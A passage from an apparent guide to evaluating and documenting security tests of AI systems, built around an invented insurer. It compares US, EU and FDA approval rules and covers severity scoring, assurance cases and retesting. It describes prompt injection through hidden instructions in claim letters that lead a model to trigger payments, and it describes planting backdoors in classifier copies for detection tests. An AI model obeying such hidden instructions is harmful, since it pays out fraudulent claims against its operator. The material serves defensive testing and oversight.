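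Adaptive attempts need a different calculation because each one depends on the last. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts. With n = 1, the formula for zero successes gives a bound of 95%, which is useless. The approver needs to know how often such a campaign succeeds against a system known to be weak.

A high attack success rate does not by itself make a test more informative. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unacceptably weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones. Failure is then nine times as likely against an acceptable system as against a weak one, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because testers count harmless lapses as successes, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5.

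### Seeded flaws

Owners can measure how well testers detect flaws by planting some and counting how many the testers find. Anthropic used this method to compare Auto Mode with human approval. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, and Auto Mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. They also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The study comes from the company that sells Auto Mode, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care.

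The experiment shows why detection rates matter. Suppose a session has a 50% chance of containing a dangerous command. If a person who catches 13.6% of such commands reports nothing, that chance falls only to 46%. If a tool that catches 89% reports nothing, it falls to about 10%. Both results assume no false alarms. Without the planted commands, nobody would have known that a person's approval was such weak evidence.

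The insurer could plant ten flaws in a copy of its system, such as a missing check in the payment function, an account with too many permissions and a weakened filter for letters. The testers should not know what the flaws are or where they are. If they find all ten, their detection rate for flaws of this kind is at least 74% at 95% confidence, because 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74. If they find only three of the ten and no real flaws, the absence of real findings is weak evidence that the system has none.

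Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones. The insurer can reduce this problem by copying flaws that earlier tests missed. Testers who know that a system contains planted flaws may also search harder than usual, which the insurer can reduce by planting flaws in only some tests. The insurer must also keep a complete list of planted flaws so that none reaches the live system.

The same method works for models. Someone at the insurer could train ten copies of the fraud classifier, each with a different backdoor, and give them to the team that searches for triggers, along with some clean copies. Six of the backdoors might be triggered by an odd phrase and four by a combination of date and amount. If the team finds all of the first kind and none of the second, a clean result for the real classifier is evidence only against backdoors triggered by odd phrases.

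## What approving bodies ask to see

Approving bodies tend to ask who did the testing, how recently, and what the owner did about the findings. They rarely ask how many planted flaws the testers found, or how high an attack's success rate could still be after a clean result. They differ on whether the model needs separate tests.

The table compares five regimes. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers systems that US federal agencies run, and the US Department of Defense adds guidance for AI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that agencies buy. The European Union's AI Act covers AI systems sold or used in the EU, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices.

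| Regime | Penetration test | Code review | Tests of the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST catalogue | In the standard set only for high-impact systems | Optional additions | Draft only | Authorizing official |
| US defence | Recommended during development | Static analysis recommended | Results go into the evidence | Authorizing official |
| FedRAMP | Required | Static analysis, for the two higher classes | None named in the testing rules | FedRAMP certifies, each agency authorises |
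| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not named | Not named | Measures against named attacks, where appropriate | Usually the provider itself |
| FDA | Report expected | Static and dynamic analysis expected | Draft guidance names attacks on models | FDA |

An insurer that uses its claims system only for its own customers may not be subject to any of these regimes, but its approver can still use some of their requirements. If the insurer sold the system to US agencies as a cloud service, it would have to meet FedRAMP's rules.

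### The US federal catalogue

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists numbered controls, which are safeguards an organisation has to put in place. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing. Its text, which appears in FedRAMP's *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring*, has blanks where the organisation fills in how often to test and which systems to test.

Control SA-11 requires the developer to plan and carry out tests, keep evidence of the results and correct the flaws. It has nine numbered enhancements, most of which name a particular method, such as static code analysis in SA-11(1) and manual code review in SA-11(4). An agency that wants either method has to select that enhancement.

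NIST also publishes baselines, which are standard sets of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. CA-8, the control for penetration testing, is only in the high baseline. An agency can therefore apply the full moderate baseline and approve a system without a penetration test.

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. In January 2026, NIST published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that estimate an outcome, as the fraud classifier does. NIST (2026) worked from its taxonomy of attacks and looked for controls to counter each one. The outline's examples are a model that predicts when machines will need repair and another that screens job applicants. The outline assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline, which does not include CA-8, so its proposal to include CA-8 would add a control.

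NIST proposes three enhancements of SA-11 for developers: threat modelling and vulnerability analysis (2), penetration testing (5), and interactive testing (9), in which a tool inside the running program monitors how it handles test inputs. The proposal doesn't include static analysis or manual code review. An organisation that followed it exactly might test its system for weeks and still miss an unsafe model loader like the one reviewers found by reading YOLOv7's code. NIST warns that its list is incomplete and plans a separate overlay for AI developers, where code review would fit naturally.

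The insurer would need several of these overlays, because NIST plans separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI and agents. The insurer's fraud classifier is predictive AI. Its language model is generative AI and also acts as an agent when it triggers payments.

NIST intended to release the predictive overlay as a public draft by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, but its project page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still had only the January outline. NIST also renamed the project that day to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, because an executive order of 29 September had required agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Older documents keep their names, so anyone looking for the guidance has to search for both names. An approver can use the outline as a list of ideas, but can't yet ask an owner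 to comply with it.

### A defence model without its own authorisation

DoD (2025), the US Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, divides a system into a model and an infrastructure layer, the computing environment that hosts the model. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorisation to operate. The model is assessed separately, and the results are added to the infrastructure's authorisation package as a body of evidence.

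The evidence should show where the model came from, how the developers trained it, what scans and security tests found, and how the team manages changes. It should also include a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components. A security assessor reviews the complete package, and the authorizing official then decides whether to approve the system.

DoD is strictest about scan results. If a scan of the infrastructure or application produces a high or critical finding, administrators have to keep working on it, and once it is fixed, data scientists retest the model in case the fix has affected it. If the team cannot fix the flaw before deployment, the official can either refuse authorisation or justify the deployment in the plan of action and milestones, with a note of the remaining risks.

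Under this rule, an official must either refuse a system that has a critical finding or justify approving it. The rule works well for an outdated library, because a scanner will find the library and rate its severity. It works less well for a language model that obeys the instructions in 30 of 100 hostile letters. No scanner will report that as a critical finding, so the rule applies only if someone has decided beforehand that 30% is too high.

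DoD doesn't supply such thresholds and acknowledges that there is currently no "one-size-fits-all answer" to which security criteria are sufficient. The evidence has to be enough for an official to reasonably accept the remaining risk, and developers should ask the official what must be confirmed at each checkpoint before a model can move to the next phase. This is sensible, since a model that sorts maintenance requests should not have to meet the same standard as one that helps to aim a weapon. But it also means that two officials could reach different decisions on the same evidence without either breaking a rule.

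The guide's tables of recommended controls list CA-8, SA-11 and static code analysis for both the infrastructure and the model, but only during development. The table for systems in use includes evasion, model extraction and injection among the threats but omits CA-8 from the controls. A team that used the tables as a checklist might never attack the finished system. DoD probably doesn't want this, since elsewhere it calls for testing under realistic, contested conditions. It also gives static analysis as its example of "code review", which is another reason to ask what a report means by that term.

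Adding a model to an approved system typically does not require a new authorisation, although the official can demand one and should if the risk has changed. Without this arrangement, a team could hardly update a model every month. But someone has to notice that the risk has changed. If the insurer worked under these rules and a backdoor entered its fraud classifier during routine retraining, the infrastructure would still be exactly as the official had approved it.

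### FedRAMP's 2022 test and the hosted model

FedRAMP's older guidance leaves much less to the tester. FedRAMP (2022) requires six attack vectors, or routes of attack:

- from outside to the provider's staff, by sending phishing emails to administrators
- from the internet to the cloud service itself
- from a customer's account to the provider's management systems
- from one customer's account to another's
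- from a mobile app to the service
- from software installed on a customer's premises to the service.

Testers may leave out a route that does not exist, such as a mobile app if the service has none. Any other omission needs the authorizing official's approval, and the assessor may record it as a high-risk finding. The provider must supply two complete customer accounts for the fourth route. Tests of routes that start from a customer's account must use the live service, because FedRAMP considers test environments rarely identical to the live one.

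The report has to cover:

- the system tested, and any departures from the rules of engagement
- the attack vectors and threat models
- when the testing took place
- the tests performed and the result of each
- each finding, with its impact, a risk rating, evidence and a recommended repair
- access paths, meaning the chains of flaws that together lead to damage.

The fourth item is particularly useful to an approver, because testers have to record attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded.

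The first test must be no more than six months old when the assessor submits the security assessment report. After that, the provider needs a new test at least every twelve months, unless an authorising body agrees to something else.

The guidance contains nothing about AI models, and the gap is widest when the model runs on someone else's cloud. Cloud services often build on one another, so FedRAMP doesn't require testers to repeat tests on a lower layer that it has already authorised. Suppose the insurer sells its claims system to agencies and rents its language model from an authorised cloud provider. Its testers can reasonably skip the provider's servers, because another assessor has already attacked them. But that assessor had no reason to send the model a claim letter with hidden instructions, and could not have known about the insurer's prompt or payment function.

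Read literally, the exemption covers only attack vectors that somebody has already addressed, so it doesn't excuse the insurer from testing for injections. But the guidance doesn't clearly require such a test either. The six routes start from outside the provider, from a customer's account, from a mobile app or from software on a customer's premises, and none of them clearly describes a stranger who only supplies text for the system to read. Assessors may add their own routes, and a good assessor would add this one.

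### What the Consolidated Rules change

In June 2026, FedRAMP replaced most of its older requirements with the Consolidated Rules for 2026. There are now four classes of certification. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's overview, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class A is a new transitional class, while B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high impact levels. FedRAMP also uses the term "certification" instead of "authorisation" to avoid confusing its own approval with the separate decision each agency must make.

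For penetration tests, the changes are considerable:

| | 2022 guidance | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six mandatory attack vectors | The provider decides |
| Frequency of tests | At least every 12 months | The provider decides; an independent assessment is due every year |
| Age of evidence at application | Test no more than 6 months old | Assessment no more than 3 months old, or up to 9 months if an assessor reviews the changes since |
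| Results | Full report with required contents | Summaries in the certification package; no separate assessment report |
| Filters and firewalls | Testers bypass them | Providers should not weaken security for a test |

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) now lists penetration testing as one of several techniques for finding vulnerabilities, alongside scanning, bug bounties and others. Those rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. FedRAMP chose the December date to match a directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA (FedRAMP public notice, 2026). Most of the other rules bind existing certificate holders from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will accept no new applications for Rev5, its older, control-based certification, after 11 June 2027 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). Rev5's successor, 20x, relies on measurable security indicators.

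Under Rev5, the yearly assessment still has to cover penetration testing. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) lists CA-8, the penetration testing control, for Class B. For Classes C and D, it lists testing by an independent team, red team exercises and static code analysis. However, checking the control every year doesn't guarantee a test every year. If a Class B provider tests every two years by its own choice, an assessor might find that it has kept to its schedule. Elevate's *FedRAMP Penetration Testing* advises providers to test at least once a year and again after significant changes. Elevate sells these tests, but the advice is sound for a system that changes as often as the insurer's.

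The status of the six attack vectors is unclear because the new rules for CA-8 do not refer to the 2022 guidance, and that guidance is missing from FedRAMP's archive of retired documents (FedRAMP, 2026). Providers still preparing a test under the old guidance should ask FedRAMP which rules it will apply.

The new freedom over scope lets a provider spend its testers' time on prompt injection without first arranging a phishing campaign. But it also lets a provider that wants to avoid finding weaknesses leave the model out of the test, and there is no list of mandatory attacks to reveal the omission. An agency should therefore read the scope before the results.

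The last row of the table matters for any model used with a filter, because a test with the insurer's letter filter on may show only that the filter works. The insurer could follow the new rule and still run some attacks with the filter off, using a copy of the system that holds no real customer data.

A change that regularly recurs as part of ongoing operations requires no notice to FedRAMP or the agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Monthly retraining seems to fit that definition, so an agency might use twelve versions of the fraud classifier in a year without hearing about any of them. A "transformative" change, one that introduces substantial new risks, requires notice 30 business days before the work starts. Replacing the language model or giving it a new tool would probably belong in this category. An agency that wants to hear about retraining should require notice of it in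 the contract.

The rules deal better with flaws that nobody can fully repair. FedRAMP distinguishes remediation, which removes a flaw, from mitigation, which reduces its risk. A provider should reduce the impact of the most damaging flaws within two days for Class C services and twelve hours for Class D, if attackers can reach the flaws from the internet and are likely to be able to exploit them. No provider can remove a language model's susceptibility to hidden instructions in twelve hours, or perhaps ever, but it can limit the damage in a few minutes by, for example, lowering a payment limit. Each quarter, the provider also has to report the vulnerabilities it has accepted, so that agencies can see which risks remain.

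### The European Union and ETSI

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) is more explicit about attacks on models than the US rules are. High-risk AI systems must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. But the article does not require a penetration test or a code review, and it sets no maximum success rate for attacks. The technical documentation must describe the security measures and include dated and signed test reports.

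For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, the provider assesses its own system and declares that it complies. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and products such as medical devices that already need an outside assessor. The provider's own approver may therefore be the last person to examine the evidence before the system goes on sale.

The list includes AI that sets prices or assesses risks for life and health insurance, but not AI that handles claims for stolen bicycles, so Article 15 probably doesn't bind the insurer. The company that supplies its language model may have a different duty, because providers of the most capable general-purpose models must carry out and document adversarial tests. They must show this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request, but the Act doesn't require them to give it to customers, so the insurer would have to ask for it in the contract.

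Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard may presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a standard for the cybersecurity of AI systems, but the standards programme missed its original 2025 deadline.

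The Act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. Because the standards were delayed, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the requirements until the standards are ready, but no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An owner should check the current consolidated text of the Act, rather than an older summary, for the date that applies to its system.

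Another European standard, ETSI's EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, is more practical. It grew out of a British code of practice and covers a system from design to disposal. Under the standard, models and systems must undergo a security assessment before developers release them. Developers should use independent testers with skills relevant to AI, and share the findings with the organisations that will operate the system. Those findings would help the insurer, which can't test its rented language model as thoroughly as the supplier can. But the standard is voluntary, and following it does not create a presumption that a system complies with the AI Act.

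### Medical devices

The FDA comes closest to asking for what an approver needs to judge a penetration test. Its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025) recommends that manufacturers submit a report covering the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, duration, methods and results of the testing. If an outside company did the work, the FDA wants the original report, so the manufacturer can't replace it with a favourable summary. It also expects fuzzing, static and dynamic code analysis, and tests of whether several flaws can be combined into one attack.

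The guidance isn't binding, but makers of devices that can connect to the internet have separate legal duties on cybersecurity, and the FDA can refuse to accept an application that doesn't address them. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI-enabled devices that also covers threats such as poisoning, evasion and model extraction.

The FDA also has a procedure for models that change. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its planned changes, how it will test each one and what result each must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The insurer's approver could approve a year of retraining in the same way. Each new version of the fraud classifier would go live only if it passed a fixed set of attacks, with the permitted number of false claims agreed in advance. Any version that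 failed would go back to the approver.

### Speed and paperwork

The law firm Wiley, in *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*, reports that stakeholders considered FedRAMP's original process for authorizing cloud services too resource-intensive and time-consuming. FedRAMP largely accepts this criticism. Its *Updating to 2026 Rules* recounts that one of the goals the White House budget office set for it in 2024 was to rapidly increase the number of available services.

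For machine-learning systems, delay also weakens the evidence. If six months pass between the test and the application, the insurer will have retrained its fraud classifier about six times, and the approver will be reading about a model that is no longer in use. The new three-month limit reduces the number of retrainings to about three.

The opposite worry is that assessors check documents without examining the system itself. FedRAMP evidently shares this worry, because it tells assessors to examine security measures at a technical level, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just look at documentation or screenshots. But its new rules also add hundreds of items to each assessment. Although FedRAMP expects most of them to be quick, an assessor on a fixed fee will be tempted to work through them as a checklist.

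Automation is FedRAMP's main answer to both complaints. Under 20x, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks for every security indicator in Class C and at least four in Class D. Automated checks suit firewalls, accounts and software versions, because a program can compare their actual settings with the intended ones every day. A program could also confirm every day that the insurer's letter filter is on, and even send it the same hundred hostile letters, but these checks would reveal little about how the filter handles an attacker who adapts.

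The complaint about speed is therefore strongest for the conventional parts of a system, where writing long descriptions of settings that a program could check takes months and adds little security. The worry about paperwork is more serious for the model, because an owner can satisfy many of these rules by completing the documents, even if nobody has ever sent the model hostile input. An approver who has to save time should cut it from the descriptions and keep the days when skilled people attack the model.

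Audits of AI developers could add evidence about rented models. Six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If the auditors look mainly at policies and responsibilities, a favourable audit of the insurer's supplier would show that the supplier is well organised, but not how often its model follows instructions in a hostile letter.

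## How to record the results for an approver

Approving bodies prescribe much of what a test report must contain, but an approver also has to see how each result affects the decision. A useful record starts with the approver's question, such as whether the insurer's language model may make small payments without a person's approval for the next six months, and then presents the evidence relevant to it. Testers tend instead to write in the order in which they worked, from scope to methods to findings.

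### The assurance case

Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries set out this kind of reasoning in an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a claim is true. The people who depend on the system need to have sufficient confidence in that claim.

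The insurer's case for automatic payments might look like this:

- Claim: an outsider who can only send letters cannot make the system pay for losses that the customer's policy excludes.
- Argument: the language model may follow hidden instructions, but the payment function checks the policy itself and refuses such payments.
- Evidence: a code review of the payment function, 300 letters with hidden instructions, and 2,000 hostile requests sent directly to the function.
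- Doubts: the letters used only 12 techniques, the tests ran on a copy of the system, and nobody tested whether a letter could raise the amount paid for a covered loss.

The approver can see from the argument which evidence matters most. In this case it is the code review and the direct requests, because the claim would hold even if the model obeyed every letter. If a programmer later moves the policy check into the system prompt, the argument fails, even with the 300 letters still on file.

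*E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), a proposal for assuring the ethics of AI systems, cites research on "assurance weakeners", which include missing evidence and faulty logic. Missing evidence is fairly easy to list, but faulty logic is harder to spot because each document may be correct on its own. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of penetration testers who look only for familiar application flaws and never check whether altered inputs can mislead the model. A safety board might separately confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable. Both reports would be favourable, but neither is evidence that the robot is safe from an attacker who manipulates its sensors.

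Someone writing an assurance case sets out to show that a claim is true and may collect only evidence that supports it. The insurer can reduce this bias by having the testers, not the team that built the system, write the list of doubts.

### The evidence for each finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues list nine elements that a report on a penetration test of an AI system should contain at a minimum. The table applies them to an invented finding at the insurer.

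| Element | Entry for the payment finding |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider who can send claim letters but has not seen the system prompt |
| Operational objective | No letter may cause a payment for a loss that the policy excludes |
| Influence surface (where the attacker can affect the system) | The text of claim letters |
| Adversarial scenario | Testers hide an instruction to pay in a letter about an excluded loss |
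| Induced behaviour | The model calls the payment function |
| Objective violation | The payment reaches the queue |
| Reproducibility evidence | 18 of 300 letters worked; none of the same 300 worked without the hidden text |
| Operational impact | Up to €200 per payment, which no claims handler sees beforehand |
| Remediation guidance | Make the payment function check the policy |

Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against descriptions such as "the model was fooled", which don't show an approver who did what or what resources it took. If people act on the model's output, the testers should also record how the output affected them. For example, they should distinguish a misleading summary that a claims handler noticed at once from one that led the handler to approve a false claim.

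Each finding then receives one of five outcomes, which call for different responses:

- Confirmed penetration: the owner has to reduce the risk or the approver has to accept it.
- Conditional penetration: the owner may be able to rule out the configurations in which the attack works.
- Behavioural susceptibility (influence that violates no objective): the owner may need to monitor the model or limit what it can do.
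- Non-security model failure: the finding goes to the people responsible for the model's quality.
- No observed penetration: the report lists the scenarios that the testers tried.

If an attack works only under certain conditions, the report should describe those conditions in as much detail as the attack. The CVE Program, which assigns public identifiers to known flaws, recommends recording the relevant configuration, the assumptions about who can reach the system, and whether the attacker has to log in. The insurer can check "Works if the web form accepts attachments" in a minute, but would have to ask the testers what "Works in some configurations" means.

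### What to add for code and models

A code review produces fewer natural traces than a penetration test, because reading leaves no log. The record should therefore contain:

- the commit, a saved version of the code with its own identifier, and the versions of all outside libraries
- the files that people read, the files that only a tool examined, and the files that nobody examined, with the reason
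- each tool's name, version, rules and settings, including any warnings that someone switched off
- the hours that each reviewer spent, and on which parts
- the instructions and the threat model that the reviewers received.

The commit identifies the source code but not the program that the insurer installed. Someone may have built the program from a later commit or with different settings. A checksum of the installed package links it to its source code if the person who built the package recorded the commit.

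Reviewers should also break down their hours by part of the system. A total of seventy hours for the whole system could include three days on the payment function or only twenty minutes. If the reviewers excluded the payment function because another team was rewriting it, they should state this on the first page.

For a test of a model, the record should contain:

- a checksum of the weights, or the supplier's exact version name if the owner has no access to them
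- the full text of the system prompt and the templates
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word
- the retrieval state, meaning which documents the system could find and which it actually fetched
- the tools that the model could call, with their permissions and limits
- the number of trials, successes and failed runs for each technique, with the same figures for ordinary inputs.

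Most of these stay the same throughout a test, so testers can record them once. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want each trial to have its own entry with the retrieved material, the model's output, its tool calls and the final state of the system. The insurer needs this detail for letters that failed too, because some may never have reached the model. If the mail system rejected 40 of 300 letters, the result is 18 of 260.

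Test material can also cause harm after the test. The false claims would poison the fraud classifier if they ended up in the data for its next retraining. If the insurer later asks a language model to summarise the test records, the model may follow instructions in the hostile letters. The records therefore belong in a separate store, with a warning on the letters.

### Severity ratings

Approvers with forty findings to read will look first at the severity ratings. Most testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of teams that respond to security incidents, set out the current version, 4.0, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023).

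A CVSS score combines up to three groups of ratings. Base ratings describe the flaw itself and assume a reasonable worst case. Threat ratings reflect whether attackers already use the flaw, and environmental ratings describe the organisation that runs the system. Testers often supply only the base score, which leaves the other two groups at their most severe values. FIRST wants the label to show which groups went into a score, so "CVSS-B 7.1" is a base score and "CVSS-BTE 7.1" uses all three. The insurer must provide the environmental ratings, because only the insurer knows its payment limit.

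CVSS works well for conventional flaws, such as a data leak between customers or a loader that runs code from a model file, but poorly for attacks that succeed only some of the time. The attack complexity rating explicitly excludes the number of attempts an attacker needs. The attack requirements rating covers conditions the attacker cannot control, but its only values are "none" and "present". Injections that work 6% and 60% of the time would probably both be rated "present".

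This simplification is sensible for most software. If a flaw depends on winning a race between two processes, an attacker can run a program that tries thousands of times in an hour. A fraudster who has to post a letter to the insurer and wait a week for the reply can't do that, and each letter leaves a record. The success rate therefore makes a real difference to the insurer's loss.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems. The scores varied little from one attack to the next, which they take as a sign that many of the rating factors do not fit such attacks. This evidence is weaker because three language models assigned the ratings and the researchers averaged and rounded them, which by itself makes scores more alike. As a check, the models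 also rated nine known software flaws and gave the official CVSS values for seven, but those values were public, so the models may have remembered them.

The problem extends beyond scores. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes that attacks on probabilistic systems also complicate how people classify, report and repair flaws.

OWASP offers an alternative for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. AIVSS starts from the CVSS base score and adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

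uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each of the ten factors, such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, receives 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the payment finding has a base score of 6.0. The insurer's model gets 1 each for autonomy and for acting on natural language, 0.5 each for tools, use of context, unpredictability and lack of transparency, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 4 × 0.4 × 0.97, or about 1.55. Without effective safeguards, the mitigation factor is 1 and the score is 7.6, which counts as high.

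The score would be 7.6 whether 18 or 180 of the 300 letters worked, since the formula has no input for a measured success rate. If the model's behaviour varied more, the factor for unpredictability would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the score to 7.7, even if the variation made the attack fail more often. With strong safeguards, the mitigation factor is 0.67 and the score is 5.1, which is below the base score of 6.0, although OWASP describes the base score as a floor. OWASP advises users not to average the scores or read anything into differences within a severity band. It calls the 0.67 provisional, and its team is also working on a method that uses decision trees instead of numbers.

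Microsoft rates attacks on its own AI products mainly by their consequences. A prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without anyone clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops to "important". For attacks that infer information about the training data or model, the rating depends on how confidential that information is. Membership inference on confidential data is moderate, while theft of a confidential model is critical. This scale is easy to apply and avoids false precision, though Microsoft considers ease of exploitation only informally. Its choices will not suit every owner. For example, Microsoft does not treat system prompt extraction as a vulnerability, but OWASP's testing guide has a test for it, so the same result may be a finding in one report and missing from another.

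Whichever of these systems the insurer uses, the approver still needs to know how often an attack works and what a success costs. Allahbakhsh and colleagues also want severity to reflect both. If the insurer expects 50 hostile letters a month, each worth up to €200, a success rate of 6% means a loss of up to about 50 × 0.06 × €200 = €600 a month. The insurer can decide before the test which monthly losses it will call low, medium or high. It can keep CVSS for conventional flaws, where other organisations' scores are useful for comparison.

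The estimate of 50 letters is the weak point, because nobody knows how many fraudsters will try. A fixed limit on total payments gives the approver a figure for the maximum loss that doesn't depend on that guess.

### Independence, redaction and retests

An approver needs to know who had an interest in the result. The record should state who paid the testers, who chose the scope, whether the testers helped build the system, and whether they also sell repairs for the problems they find. Testers can work closely with the owner and remain independent. FedRAMP allows its assessors to discuss better testing methods with a provider and suggest improvements, as long as they keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims and report disagreements plainly. If the insurer's engineers dispute a finding, the report should keep the finding and include their objection so that the approver can judge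 the dispute.

The approver should see the full report, but owners often have good reasons to remove passages before they pass it on to others. A customer of the system doesn't need passwords, personal data from claims or the wording of a working attack. The owner should still leave in the scope, the number of trials, the success rates and the untested areas, since nobody can interpret the findings without them. The owner should also label each gap with what was removed, for example "wording of four successful letters", and give the reason. FedRAMP requires assessors to verify that a provider has not changed the meaning of the assessors' summaries, and the insurer could ask its testers to do the same for a redacted report.

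Kressel and colleagues advise treating a model as sensitive if it has changed after exposure to sensitive information, so a copy of the fraud classifier kept as evidence needs the same protection as the claims it was trained on.

After a repair, the record should show the retest result beside the original one. An approver who sees only "0 of 300" does not learn that the attack once worked. The entry should list the versions tested before and after the repair, who repeated the test, how many of the original attacks the testers repeated, and how many new ones they tried.

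FedRAMP distinguishes verification, which checks whether the provider did what it documented, from validation, which checks whether doing so has the intended result. Both apply to repairs. A reviewer can verify that the payment function now contains the policy check, and testers can validate that hostile letters no longer lead to payments. The testers should also run ordinary letters, because a function that refuses every payment would pass the test with hostile letters.

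### When a result goes out of date

Kapusta and colleagues consider it essential to re-examine AI systems periodically or after particular events, and they say any declaration of assurance depends on it. A date alone is a poor guide to whether a result still holds, because a system can change the day after its test or stay the same for a year. The record should therefore list the changes that would invalidate each result.

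| Change | Results that need a new test or review |
|---|---|
| Retraining of the fraud classifier | Evasion, poisoning, backdoors, model extraction, membership inference |
| New version of the language model | All prompt injection results |
| New system prompt or templates | Prompt injection success rates |
| New tool, wider permission or higher limit | Consequences of prompt injection; review of the tool's code |
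| New source of documents | Indirect prompt injection through that source |
| Change to reviewed code | Review of the changed files and of the code that depends on them |
| Newly published attack | Clean results for that class of attack |

The last row applies even if the insurer has changed nothing, because a clean result covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried.

Rented models need extra attention because the supplier may update them without notice. The insurer can ask for a fixed version in the contract. It can also send the model the same 50 questions every week and compare the answers with those it gave at the time of the test. A sudden change would suggest a new version, although small differences may be due to chance.

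Some changes don't need a full test. If a programmer corrects a spelling mistake in the insurer's letters to customers, someone can note why no result depends on it. An assurance case saves work because an engineer can follow the argument from the changed part to the claims that rely on it and leave the other claims alone. Zhou and Chen point out that developers of machine-learning systems have to keep updating the case as data and performance change, so someone at the insurer needs time for this.

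### The insurer's completed file

All names, dates, amounts and results in the following file are invented.

The approver, the insurer's head of risk, has to decide whether the claims system may run from March 2027 with automatic payments of up to €200. Two testers from an outside company attacked a copy of the system for 15 working days in January. Two reviewers from the same company spent 70 hours on the code, including 26 on the payment function, 14 on the model loader and 11 on the prompt templates. They excluded the mobile app, which cannot reach either model. The outside company did not help build the system and sells no security products. The file contains the commit, the checksum of the fraud classifier's weights, the version of the rented language model and the text of its system prompt.

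The first page of results is a coverage table. An attack class is "tested" if the testers tried every route in the threat model, "partly tested" if they tried only some, and "untested" if they tried none. These labels describe only how much was tried, so a "tested" class can still have serious findings.

| Attack class | Coverage | Work done and reason for any gap |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through servers and accounts | Tested | Attacks from the internet and from an ordinary employee's account |
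| Leak between customers | Tested | Two test accounts, plus a review of the cache code |
| Malicious model file | Tested | Review of the loader, plus harmless test files |
| Indirect prompt injection | Partly tested | Letters only; policy documents left out because only four employees can edit them |
| Direct prompt injection | Untested | Only claims handlers can type to the model, and the threat model excludes them |
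| Evasion | Partly tested | Changes to wording and dates; no altered photographs, because the testers lacked the skills |
| Poisoning | Untested | The insurer has no separate environment in which to retrain the classifier |
| Backdoor in the fraud classifier | Untested | The testers had no search method for this type of model |
| Backdoor in the language model | Untested | The supplier does not release the weights |
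| Model extraction | Partly tested | Review of request limits; nobody trained a copy |
| Membership inference | Untested | Outsiders see only a decision, so the insurer gave this low priority |
| Resource exhaustion | Partly tested | Long letters only; the test budget did not cover a search for the most expensive one |

An owner that draws up such a table from memory will leave out the same attack classes it forgot to test. The insurer took its rows from the attack names in NIST's taxonomy and compared them with OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard, a catalogue of 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. The comparison showed that nobody had checked whether the system's logs would reveal an attack, so the insurer added that check to the next test. The insurer cites each requirement with its version, as in v1.0-C9.4.3, because the numbering may change.

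Some of the reasons in the table are better than others. Leaving out policy documents is defensible as long as only four people can edit them. Missing skills are a reason to hire someone else next time. The lack of a retraining environment is more serious, because the classifier learns from claims that strangers submit.

#### Findings and retests

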